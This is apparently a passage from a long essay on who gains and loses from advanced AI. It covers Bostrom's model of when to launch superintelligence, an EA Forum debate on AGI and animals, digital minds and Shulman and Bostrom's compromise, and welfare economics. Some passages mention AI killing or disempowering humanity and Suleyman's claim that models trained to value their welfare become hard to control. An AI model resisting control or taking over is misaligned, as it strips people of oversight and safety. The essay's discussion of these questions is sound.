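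In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) expect income from AI to weaken governments' incentive to look after their citizens. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their citizens. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate people or listen to them than one funded by taxes on their work.

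For example, a government might replace wages with a monthly payment twice as high as today's average wage. Measured incomes would rise, but people would lose political influence. Workers can strike and taxpayers can resist, whereas people who depend on a payment would have little to withhold if the government halved it. Nearly all the forecasts in this section leave out political influence, so they would not count this loss.

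The argument depends on economic usefulness being a main source of political power, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always is. Pensioners do not work, but they have great influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Its experience suggests that voters can keep control of a windfall if they already have power, which is less encouraging for people in autocracies or weak democracies.

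There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others, because no state has yet run for long without needing its people's labour. The World Bank describes a milder, more immediate concern, that AI gives governments new tools for surveillance and disinformation. It also gives examples of AI that strengthens citizens' position, such as a Ukrainian tool that detects suspicious government contracts and helps direct complaints to law enforcement.

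### Why poor countries might catch up

The World Bank is more optimistic than most of these forecasts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) reported that the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" for developing economies. The Bank reasons that poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and that training more can take generations. A tool that supplies even part of that expertise is therefore worth more where people have no expert to turn to.

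In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori taught mathematics by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year of extra learning for about five dollars per pupil. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images increased the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent. Gains like these may hardly show up in GDP for years, so the growth forecasts could understate how much AI helps poor people.

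AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40, and computers and the internet took 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. About a fifth of small firms across six developing countries use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States.

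Cheap and open models help, because a local developer can adapt one without paying to train it. The World Bank lists eight families of models that are free to use or modify, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Despite their own forecast, Cerutti and colleagues do not rule out that poorer countries will leapfrog ahead. They point to M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by phone without a bank branch. It spread faster than mobile payments did in many rich countries.

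Counting users can make access to AI look more equal than it is. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts nearly 70 per cent of AI's 1.2 billion users in developing countries. But most of humanity lives there, so only about one person in eight in those countries uses AI, compared with about one in four elsewhere. In some rich countries two people in three use AI, while in many low-income countries only about 5 per cent do. A UN panel has warned that AI's rapid spread may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026).

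Open models may also become less common at the frontier. The World Bank finds that their share of notable new releases has fallen steadily since 2020. Evidence on health is thin, as only 0.2 per cent of the articles on AI in health care that the Bank examined measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. In Kenya, an AI business adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small firms that were already doing well, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

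The strongest argument for optimism is that much of the gap could be narrowed. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains to slower adoption, and the rest to the kinds of jobs people do. Governments can help speed up adoption, but basic shortages stand in the way. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools lack regular electricity, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Tutoring by text message can reach pupils with poor connections, but it requires them to be able to read.

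Cerutti and colleagues find that raising each poorer group's preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country among its peers would narrow the gap with rich countries but not close it. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, use the longer record of how countries move between levels of productivity. They estimate that a country in the lowest group can expect to stay there about 25 years if its people's education and skills are above a certain threshold, and about 65 years if they are below it. The pattern does not prove that schooling causes the faster escape, and it comes from a time before advanced AI. The wait could shrink if AI makes it much easier to learn and adapt new technology. But if AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, Imam and Temple expect it to reinforce existing gaps, even in countries where everyone has access to it.

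## Can the same AI outcome be good for one generation and bad for another?

Forecasts for countries and income groups combine people of all ages, but age makes a large difference if advanced AI could either lengthen people's lives or kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if we count only the people alive today. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart disease considering a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution nearly everyone alive now will die within several decades.

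In his simplest model, the choice is between launching immediately and never launching. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds and gives everyone more years of life. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × years left after success > years left without AI

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that success would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Because that is 35 times as long as 40 years, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

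### Splitting the average by age

Bostrom also considers a modest success that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because medicine still can't stop ageing. The average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. He gives this figure only for the average person, so the rest of the table below comes from putting other ages and a risk of 30 per cent into his formula.

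| Years left without AI | Years left after success | Break-even risk | Expected years at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 17.5 |
| 40 (average) | 60 | 33% | 42 |
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 56 |

A launch with a 30 per cent risk passes a test based on average remaining life expectancy, because it raises that average from 40 years to 42. But it lowers life expectancy for young people. Someone with 60 years left loses four years in expectation, while someone with five years left gains more than twelve.

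The split between old and young nearly disappears if success gives people 1,400 years of life. The break-even risk is then 99.6 per cent for someone with five years left to live and 95.7 per cent for someone with 60, so almost any launch that benefits the average person also benefits the young. This assumes that people value a year of life in the 31st century as much as they value next year.

Many people value a year of life in the distant future less than a year today, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, ρ. A year of life t years from now counts as e^(−ρt) of a year today, so at his medium rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 per cent. If a person's chance of dying each year is a constant m, the discounted value of the rest of their life is 1/(m + ρ). The average person's 40 remaining years fall to 18 and the 1,400 years fall to about 33,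 which lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 44 per cent.

Discounting also makes the acceptable risk depend on age again. With the same formula, the break-even risk is 34 per cent for someone with 60 years left and 87 per cent for someone with five. A 40 per cent risk would therefore be worth taking for the average person but not for the young, even if success brought 1,400 years of life. The gap narrows if life after success is also much better. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk would be 72 per cent for the average person and 67 per cent for the young person.

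### Who pays for waiting

Launching now or never is not the only choice. Safety research could lower the risk while people wait, although some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom derives the wait that gives the highest life expectancy:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, so r is about 0.105. Without discounting, the best wait before launching is about eight months. It rises to 2.6 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent and to 3.8 years at 5 per cent.

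These waits are for the average person. If we apply the undiscounted formula to different ages, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years, and someone with five years left should want to launch at once. More than half of the people with five years left would die during a four-year wait. Any single launch date is therefore worse for some people than another date would be.

The formula also makes waiting look deadlier than it is. An average of 40 remaining years, at a constant death rate, means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people are at ages when few die. With the real death rate, the best wait in the same example rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population would grow older in the meantime.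 A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after success, so they would lose almost no expected years by waiting until they begin to age.

Bostrom warns that if the people who decide are never very old or very sick, each new group could find its own reasons for delay. Steady progress on safety would weaken those reasons, because the lower the risk, the less time anyone should want to wait. But if progress stalled with the risk still substantial, healthy young decision-makers could keep putting off the launch while older people died.

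In a more detailed model, he assumes that researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they have a finished system to study. The best policy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

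### Does priority for the worse off mean hurrying?

Bostrom openly discusses the conflict between groups in a section on distribution. He writes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and the poor would be risking a life that is already worse for the chance of a much better one. In the modest case with 20 extra years, the break-even risk is 33 per cent for someone whose life would be no better than before and 93 per cent for someone whose life would be ten times as good.

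Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, would then favour an earlier date than simply adding up the benefits would. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because lives there are shorter.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off, and length of life can enter that judgement in four ways.

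| Who counts as better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with more years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| People who have already lived longer | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be longer | People whose lives would be short without AI | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who have reached about 70 (the "full cup") | The young, who may never get there | Much later |

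The third row favours haste in rich countries because decades of medical progress will probably let children there live to a greater age than people who are now about 80. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because infant mortality is high.

Bostrom rejects the second way with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill both at 30, and there is only one dose of a medicine that would let whoever takes it live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because they have lived fewer years so far.

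The "full cup" view compares a person to a cup that about seventy years of life will fill, after which more years add little. This makes the best wait before launch longer, because most of the 1,400 years would come after the cup is full. The view also counts the young as worse off than the old, and a failed launch would take away the years that matter most to them, while the old have little to lose either way.

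Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about whose claim to more years is stronger. We could believe that an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would enjoy twenty more years equally and still give them to the 20-year-old, because the 80-year-old has already had a long life.

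The third way can also favour waiting if we apply it to the lives people actually end up with. Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without AI. But if a launch fails, children will have the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off in each possible outcome would therefore put a lot of weight on avoiding that failure.

### If only some people get the extra years

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more and that people involved in a successful launch might make unusual profits, but he treats both as outside the paper's scope. This leaves a gap in the prioritarian argument that the poor have more to gain, because that argument depends on the gains reaching them.

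Suppose that success gives half of the world a life expectancy of 1,400 years and leaves the other half at 40. Average life expectancy is then 720 years, and the break-even risk based on that average is still 94 per cent. The excluded half gains nothing from success, so any risk makes them worse off.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where one reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. World life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, so even a tiny risk would fail the test. The formula therefore rules out extreme exclusion, but it can easily allow billions of people to be excluded.

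### What his critics said

Readers on the forum also objected that people care about their children's happiness and the world continuing, not just how many good years they get themselves. Bostrom replied that he had considered care for relatives and thinks its effects could roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might accept more haste for their parents' sake. He also wrote that he would neither argue that counting only existing people is correct nor endorse it all things considered, but that he sees it as one part of a more plausible view.

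Another reader tested how much depends on that choice by assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years, and average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to 6.

But the sacrifice is very unequal. At the model's high death rate, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those eleven years. The survivors would have a longer life expectancy than if everyone had launched after eight months, because the launch would be safer. The ten per cent figure is an average across people who would miss the benefits entirely and people who would gain from the wait.

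Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The formula then treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the second option is horrible and the first is even worse, because it will probably leave no one to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These are good reasons not to choose by life expectancy alone, but the formula doesn't include them.

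One critic imagined earlier generations using the same reasoning. If success means living 1,400 years, even a 4 per cent chance of it beats an ordinary life, so people in 1900 should have taken that gamble if offered it, and probably nobody would be alive today. A defender could correctly reply that nobody in 1900 had such an offer, but the example still shows how little the formula protects anyone born later.

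Readers also questioned the 1,400-year figure and said Bostrom had neglected other ways to extend life. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if success brought a billion years of life. He also agreed that better longevity medicine would make a longer wait optimal. His paper models that possibility without estimating how likely it is.

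In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This would be a real check on a small group of developers, but it would protect the young less well, because children have the most years to lose and normally can't vote.

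Haggstrom also fears that policymakers will take the paper as a guide. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, has already reproduced its abstract in the post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions that giving priority to the worse off favors shorter timelines, but only the full paper mentions that young and healthy people should generally want longer ones.

### People who are not born yet

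Unlike Bostrom's person-affecting view, an impersonal view includes everyone who might be born later. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the expected number of future beings is vast and that we can improve their prospects, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. They conclude that effects on the far future should guide the most important decisions we face today.

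The eleven-year wait shows how much the two views can differ. It lowers the risk at launch by about 12 percentage points compared with waiting eight months. If humanity's survival would lead to a trillion future lives, that reduction saves 120 billion lives in expectation. At today's death rate, about 640 million more people would die of ordinary causes during the longer wait. On the impersonal view, waiting is clearly better. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays that make extinction less likely can be best on that view.

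But those 640 million people would lose their chance of a much longer life, and most of the benefit would go to people who don't exist yet. One commenter who favours faster AI development complained that if we count more than 10²³ possible future people, the billions alive today become a rounding error. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably accept a policy, raise a related objection to longtermism. Sacrificing the present generation can therefore be what makes an outcome good overall, while a hasty launch can look good because later generations aren't counted.

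A discount rate can change this balance, but it means something different when we apply it between generations. Bostrom applies it to years within the lives of existing people, who may care less about their own distant future. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, this makes them more cautious, because a prize that lies mostly centuries away is worth less to them. If we also discount the lives of people born later, we become less cautious about extinction. At 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 400 deaths two centuries from now, compared with 20 at 1.5 per cent.

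A person may be free to discount their own old age, but counting someone else less because of their date of birth is much harder to justify. There are better reasons to discount, such as the chance that future people will never exist or will be much richer than we are. Anyone who discounts for these reasons should state their estimate of the chance or the difference in wealth, so that readers can dispute it.

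### The generation that pays for the transition

Bostrom's models assume that success improves life as soon as it arrives, but a real transition could make life worse first. Suppose that for fifteen years AI leaves workers earning 20 per cent less than they would have without it, and after that twice as much. Suppose also that everyone starts work at 20 and retires at 65.

- A worker who is 50 at the start loses three years' earnings and retires just as the gains arrive.
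- A worker who is 20 loses the same amount, then gains thirty years' earnings.
- A child who is 5 starts work when the gains begin and gains 45 years' earnings.

The three workers gain an average of 23 years' earnings, but the oldest only loses. Many workers in early industrial Britain also missed the wage growth that came after 1850. But the older generation need not be the main loser. Some of the 2026 evidence on hiring suggests that AI may hurt people at the start of their careers first, and a bad start could lower their earnings for years.

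With radical life extension, a 50-year-old who became young again could work for centuries in the richer economy and would soon recover three years' lost earnings. The permanent losers would be people who never got the treatment or died before it arrived. At today's death rate, about 930 million people would die during a fifteen-year transition without seeing any of the gains that followed.

One forum reader argued that slower progress could be better even for people alive now, because rapid AI development might cause mass unemployment and leave governments struggling to respond. With more time, companies could shrink some occupations through retirement instead of dismissing people. But a slower transition also delays the gains, including any medical ones, so older workers who keep their jobs might miss a cure that faster progress would have brought in time.

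Governments could instead borrow to compensate the losers. In the forum debate, Bostrom observed that governments often burden future generations with debt to pay for current consumption. Such borrowing is usually criticised, but here the later generation would be much richer because of a change that hurt the earlier one. If the government borrowed three years' earnings for the 50-year-old, the child could repay the sum with interest and still be much better off. This works only where the later gains arrive and the government can tax them. A country that lost its call centres to a foreign AI provider might have no boom of its own to fund the repayments.

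## If AI goes well for humans, does it go well for animals and digital minds?

The populations discussed so far have all been human, except for the animals and digital beings in the common-sense utopia. In March 2026, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026).

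An earlier draft of the debate question, in *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, used the phrase "other sentient beings". The organiser, Toby Tremlett (2026), explained in *AGI & Animals* that he named animals to signal that the debate wasn't mainly about digital minds. Anyone logged in to the forum could vote on a slider from full disagreement to full agreement and add a comment. Users also wrote 18 posts for the week, according to the forum's highlights page, *Best of*. Four invited participants answered questions in a two-hour written symposium.

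The final vote leaned slightly towards disagreement. Steven Rouk, who commented on the result, saw one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with a large gap around "mostly agree".

The voters were self-selected and came from a community that cares unusually strongly about animals. In an earlier debate week, 564 votes on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health averaged 0.70, where 1 meant full agreement. Voters also interpreted the slider differently. The announcement defined "probably" as a 70 per cent chance, so someone sure that the chance was 60 per cent should have disagreed completely. Michael Dickens, who put it at about 70 per cent, wondered if he should vote in the exact middle. The result therefore can't be read as a probability or as a sample of public opinion, but it does show that people who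 think about both AI and animals are far from agreeing that success for one population carries over to another. Their reasons are more informative than the vote count.

### Can AI end factory farming?

Many voters noted that industrialisation made people much richer but also led to factory farming, so they saw no reason to expect the next big technology to be better for animals.

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, is more hopeful and puts the chance that animals do well at about 70 per cent, partly because their future looks so bleak without advanced AI. Meat consumption is rising, vegetarianism is stagnant, and the best he would expect by 2100 is more factory farms with somewhat less cruel methods. AI could break that trend, for example by speeding up work on cultivated meat, grown from animal cells. He also notes that many alignment researchers hope to build systems that can grow morally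 instead of fixing today's opinions.

Kankyoku still thinks that even a 10 per cent chance of disaster for animals would be too high to ignore. He wants developers to train models specifically to consider animals, because models that give compassionate answers to ethical questions may drop those concerns during a practical task. His evidence is tentative. He first suggested that Anthropic's Claude models had improved on a test of harm to animals because the company added animal welfare to the principles it trains them on. He later withdrew that explanation and credited Anthropic's broader approach to teaching values.

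Hannah McKay, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, questions the assumption that AI would "solve" cultivated meat. Someone has to direct AI at the problem in the first place, and then several obstacles have to fall. She illustrates this with made-up probabilities:

| Step | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| AI solves the remaining science | 95% |
| Producers can scale up affordably | 85% |
| Regulators speed up | 50% |
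| Political opposition eases | 40% |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% |
| All five, if independent | 11% |

One analysis she cites found that cultivating even 0.3 per cent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. Several American states, as well as Italy and Hungary, have already banned or restricted cultivated meat.

Most of the pessimism in the table comes from the two political steps. If regulators and politicians posed no obstacle, the combined chance would be 57 per cent instead of 11. Dickens objected that we should expect no such obstacle once AI does nearly everything better than people, because today's political system would not survive. McKay replied that existing institutions and tastes might last for a while even then. Another reader pointed out that governments can reverse a ban, so the political outcome isn't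 settled once and for all. The 11 per cent is therefore a poor guide to whether factory farming ever ends, but a long delay would still mean many more animals living in it.

Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* also expects institutions and consumers to hold the industry back more than research does, if AI tools fulfil their promise. In *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway*, a forum user called Bella points out that the technology would not help with potentially 2 billion consumers if the meat weren't halal. A leading authority on Islamic law approved cultivated meat, with conditions, in May 2025.

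Cultivated meat may not even become cheaper than meat from animals. In theory it has an advantage, because animals spend energy on growing bones and thinking, but *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* notes that farmed shrimp need less than two kilos of feed per kilo of growth, which leaves little waste to eliminate. With very advanced technology, both kinds of meat might cost almost nothing relative to people's wealth. Shoppers could then choose by taste or habit, and whether animals are still farmed would depend on what people value.

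### Most animals are wild

Most animals live in the wild, so ending factory farming would help only a small minority. In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?* (2026), Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that AGI will go well for wild animals if it goes well for humans.

He thinks AI is most likely to go well for humans if developers align it with something close to the average person's values today. Those values permit factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in nature. If AI fixed them in place, nobody could outgrow them. He expects advanced AI in roughly five to 25 years, which leaves little time to change those values first. A review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare, although Anthropic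 has since added it to its principles.

His estimate also uses a stricter standard for animals than for humans. AI goes well for humans if they are at least as well off as now. It goes well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh the bad ones, in a clearly better ratio than today. A future exactly like the present would therefore count as a success for humans and a failure for animals. He sets the stricter standard because he doesn't think animals are well off now. But a future that abolished factory farms and left nature alone could be a real improvement for animals and still not meet that standard.

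A stricter definition of AI going well for humans could raise the estimated chance that it also goes well for animals. In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), Lee Wall said that a future with today's values fixed in place, or with power in a few hands, has not gone well for humans either. This definition excludes many of the worst futures for animals before anyone estimates a probability. Wall expected a lot of "false disagreement" in the debate because people would be using different definitions.

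The prospects differ a lot between farmed and wild animals, and with whether values can still change:

| | Today's values become fixed | Values can keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | Farming ends if substitutes win on price and taste | Farming could also end because more people object to it |
| Wild animals | People ignore suffering in nature and may spread it to other planets | People might learn to reduce it, or make it worse by trying |

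Eckerström Liedholm worries about spreading wildlife into space because the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, while people could seed a very large number of planets with life. Another symposium participant, who writes as Jo_, thought that most AI futures would be better for animals, but that a small chance of filling other planets with wildlife could outweigh all of them.

Good intentions toward animals also don't reliably lead to good outcomes for them. Jo_ argued that land use has affected wild animals far more than moral concern for them has. A society that loves nature might preserve vast forests where many animals live short, painful lives, while an indifferent one might build over them. Building would be better for wild animals only if their suffering outweighs their enjoyment. Eckerström Liedholm thinks this is somewhat more likely than not, but is very uncertain. If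 most wild lives are worth living, destroying the forest is a loss for the animals.

### Why Buhler suspends judgement

Jim Buhler voted "0% agree", meaning that we have no good reason to believe animals would do well or to believe the opposite, though the vote alone looks like the most pessimistic answer possible.

His post asks whether reducing the risk that AI kills or disempowers humanity is good for animals. Animal farming would hardly exist without humans in charge, so preventing a takeover means at least some additional farming. For animals to benefit overall, wild animals must gain enough to make up for it. Buhler considers four ways this could happen:

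- Humans could create large numbers of happy animals, perhaps on other planets.
- The catastrophe that humans avoid might also have wiped out wildlife that was better off existing.
- Humans could deliberately and successfully improve life in the wild.
- Humans could shrink wild populations by accident, which helps if those lives are bad.

Buhler finds none of them safe to assume. The last is the most popular, and one writer gave it a probability of 65 per cent, but Buhler sees no reason to prefer 65 to 37. The same objection applies to Eckerström Liedholm's 30 per cent and Kankyoku's 70, which are best read as summaries of the two writers' arguments.

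Buhler also compares a future that goes well for humans with one in which AI takes over, rather than with today. Suppose factory farming would end in 2050 in the first future but in 2035 in the second. Farmed animals in the first future would end up better off than they are today, but they would go through fifteen more years of factory farming than they would after a takeover. Buhler doesn't recommend a takeover. He concludes that supporters of AI safety can't claim to help every species, and that they have to either defend giving priority to humans or do enough extra work for animals to offset the harm.

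Giving animals full weight could be dangerous for people. Eckerström Liedholm warns that an AI that simply added up welfare might treat humanity as negligible beside tiny, extremely numerous creatures such as marine copepods. Digital minds could create the same conflict, though people would have chosen to make them.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A *super-patient* is a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than a human. The paper mostly discusses super-beneficiaries because super-patients are more controversial.

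Digital minds could take little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year, although running faster takes more hardware.

Digital minds might also feel stronger pleasures than we do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A designer could remove that imbalance. If welfare means getting what you want, a designer could also create minds with high welfare by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some versions of this theory exclude such odd desires,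 but Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways to create super-beneficiaries, and each major theory of welfare allows some of them.

A future with digital minds could be excellent for humans but terrible for the minds. Software companies routinely replace old versions with better ones. If they treated digital workers the same way, they could create a mind, put it to work, delete it when a more productive version came out, and repeat this on a vast scale. Human incomes and lifespans might rise sharply, and the forecasts in the earlier sections would show no loss. How bad this would be depends partly on whether a deleted mind has died young or survives in some sense if a near-identical copy keeps running.

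Total welfare could also rise sharply while most humans lose. Suppose ten people share a basic income fund of 100, so each gets 10, and a person needs 5 to live. Then 90 digital minds arrive with an equal claim, and each needs only 0.1. Everyone now gets 1, which is ten times what a digital mind needs but too little for a person to survive. If the digital minds can also vote, they can outvote the humans 90 to 10 on any change to the rules.

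Simply adding up welfare would favour giving digital minds everything. On a person-affecting view, we have no duty to create happy new beings, and we have a reason not to if they would harm people already alive. This gives humans some protection before digital minds are created, but not afterwards, because the minds' welfare then counts too.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For someone who adds up welfare, this is almost as good as giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Total resources would have to grow to 10,000 times today's level before a 0.01 per cent share matched what humanity has now. The split also doesn't determine which humans would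 get that share.

The compromise also has to last when humans are a tiny minority. Governments could limit how fast digital minds copy themselves, or make copies share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept similar rules for people if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes. Another option is to design most digital minds to support human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this might be objectionable even if the minds were happy with it, much as many people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal.

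### What if AI feels nothing?

These conflicts matter much less if digital minds have no welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. A system's own answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Robert Long, who directs the AI welfare research group Eleos, thinks developers should still ask but treat the answers cautiously. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* questions whether it makes sense for developers to ask a product they made what it is like.

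Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, denies that today's systems are conscious or suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he mainly argues that the debate about real consciousness is a distraction, because systems that merely seem conscious could lead people to demand AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to "build AI for people, not to be people". Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'*, reports that Suleyman also worries that talk of "model welfare" will worsen delusions and make vulnerable people more dependent on chatbots.

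In June 2026, Microsoft's AI chief criticised Anthropic for speculating about Claude's possible consciousness in the document that shapes the model's behaviour (eWeek, *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'*, 2026). By December he was also arguing that models would become very hard to control if their training taught them that their welfare mattered (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

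The basic income example shows why Suleyman's worry is worth taking seriously. If the 90 digital minds feel nothing, ten people lose their livelihoods and nobody gains. But if the digital minds can suffer, training them not to seem conscious would only make the suffering harder to notice. His approach guards well against giving software rights it doesn't need, but it doesn't protect a mind that people wrongly treat as a tool.

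Some agreement is possible before anyone settles the question of consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom want people to plan in advance which kinds of digital minds to create, and Suleyman would rather companies didn't build anything that seems to be a person. Both views count against mass-producing minds that might suffer or might have a claim to income and votes. But proof of consciousness might change less than either side expects, since factory farms keep raising pigs even though few people doubt that pigs can suffer.

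## Can welfare economics make the losers visible?

Welfare economics studies when one state of affairs is better than another for the people in it. Some of its methods combine everyone's welfare into one judgement, while others consider each person's separately. We can apply both kinds of method to the ten-person world, where outcome X makes the leading pair very rich but cuts incomes in the poor region from 5 to 3.

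### A payment that nobody has to make

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a more permissive test than Pareto's. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. In one of Kaldor's examples, Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs hurt landlords. He thought that whether to compensate them was a political question outside economics.

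X passes easily, since seven people gain 750 in total and three lose 6. It passes even when the alternative is Y, because the leading pair would gain 600 and the other eight would lose 86. If the leading pair compensated the three losers, X would be a Pareto improvement on a world without AI, but it passes the test even if they don't. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) observe in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* that conventional cost-benefit analysis relies on the possibility of compensation, although compensation is rare.

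In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) say economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that AI can make everybody better off. They ask under what conditions it would.

Korinek and Stiglitz begin by imagining an insurance market where people buy cover before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Workers whose wages fell would collect a payout, so everyone would gain from AI. Nobody sells such a policy, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that hasn't been invented. By the time people can describe AI well enough to insure against it, the premium is already high. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see payments to displaced workers as a substitute for insurance that would have been sold in an ideal market, and reject the idea that these payments interfere with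 efficiency.

Without that insurance, AI can still be a Pareto improvement if markets work well and the government can cheaply move money from winners to losers, and does so. If transfers are costly, for example because taxes discourage investment, they may reduce output so much that the workers still lose. If markets work badly, even free transfers may not be enough, because an innovation can shrink the total benefit available to share. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods made crop prices collapse, and many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities. Farmers also bought fewer manufactured goods, so urban workers lost too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression and don't say that AI will repeat it.

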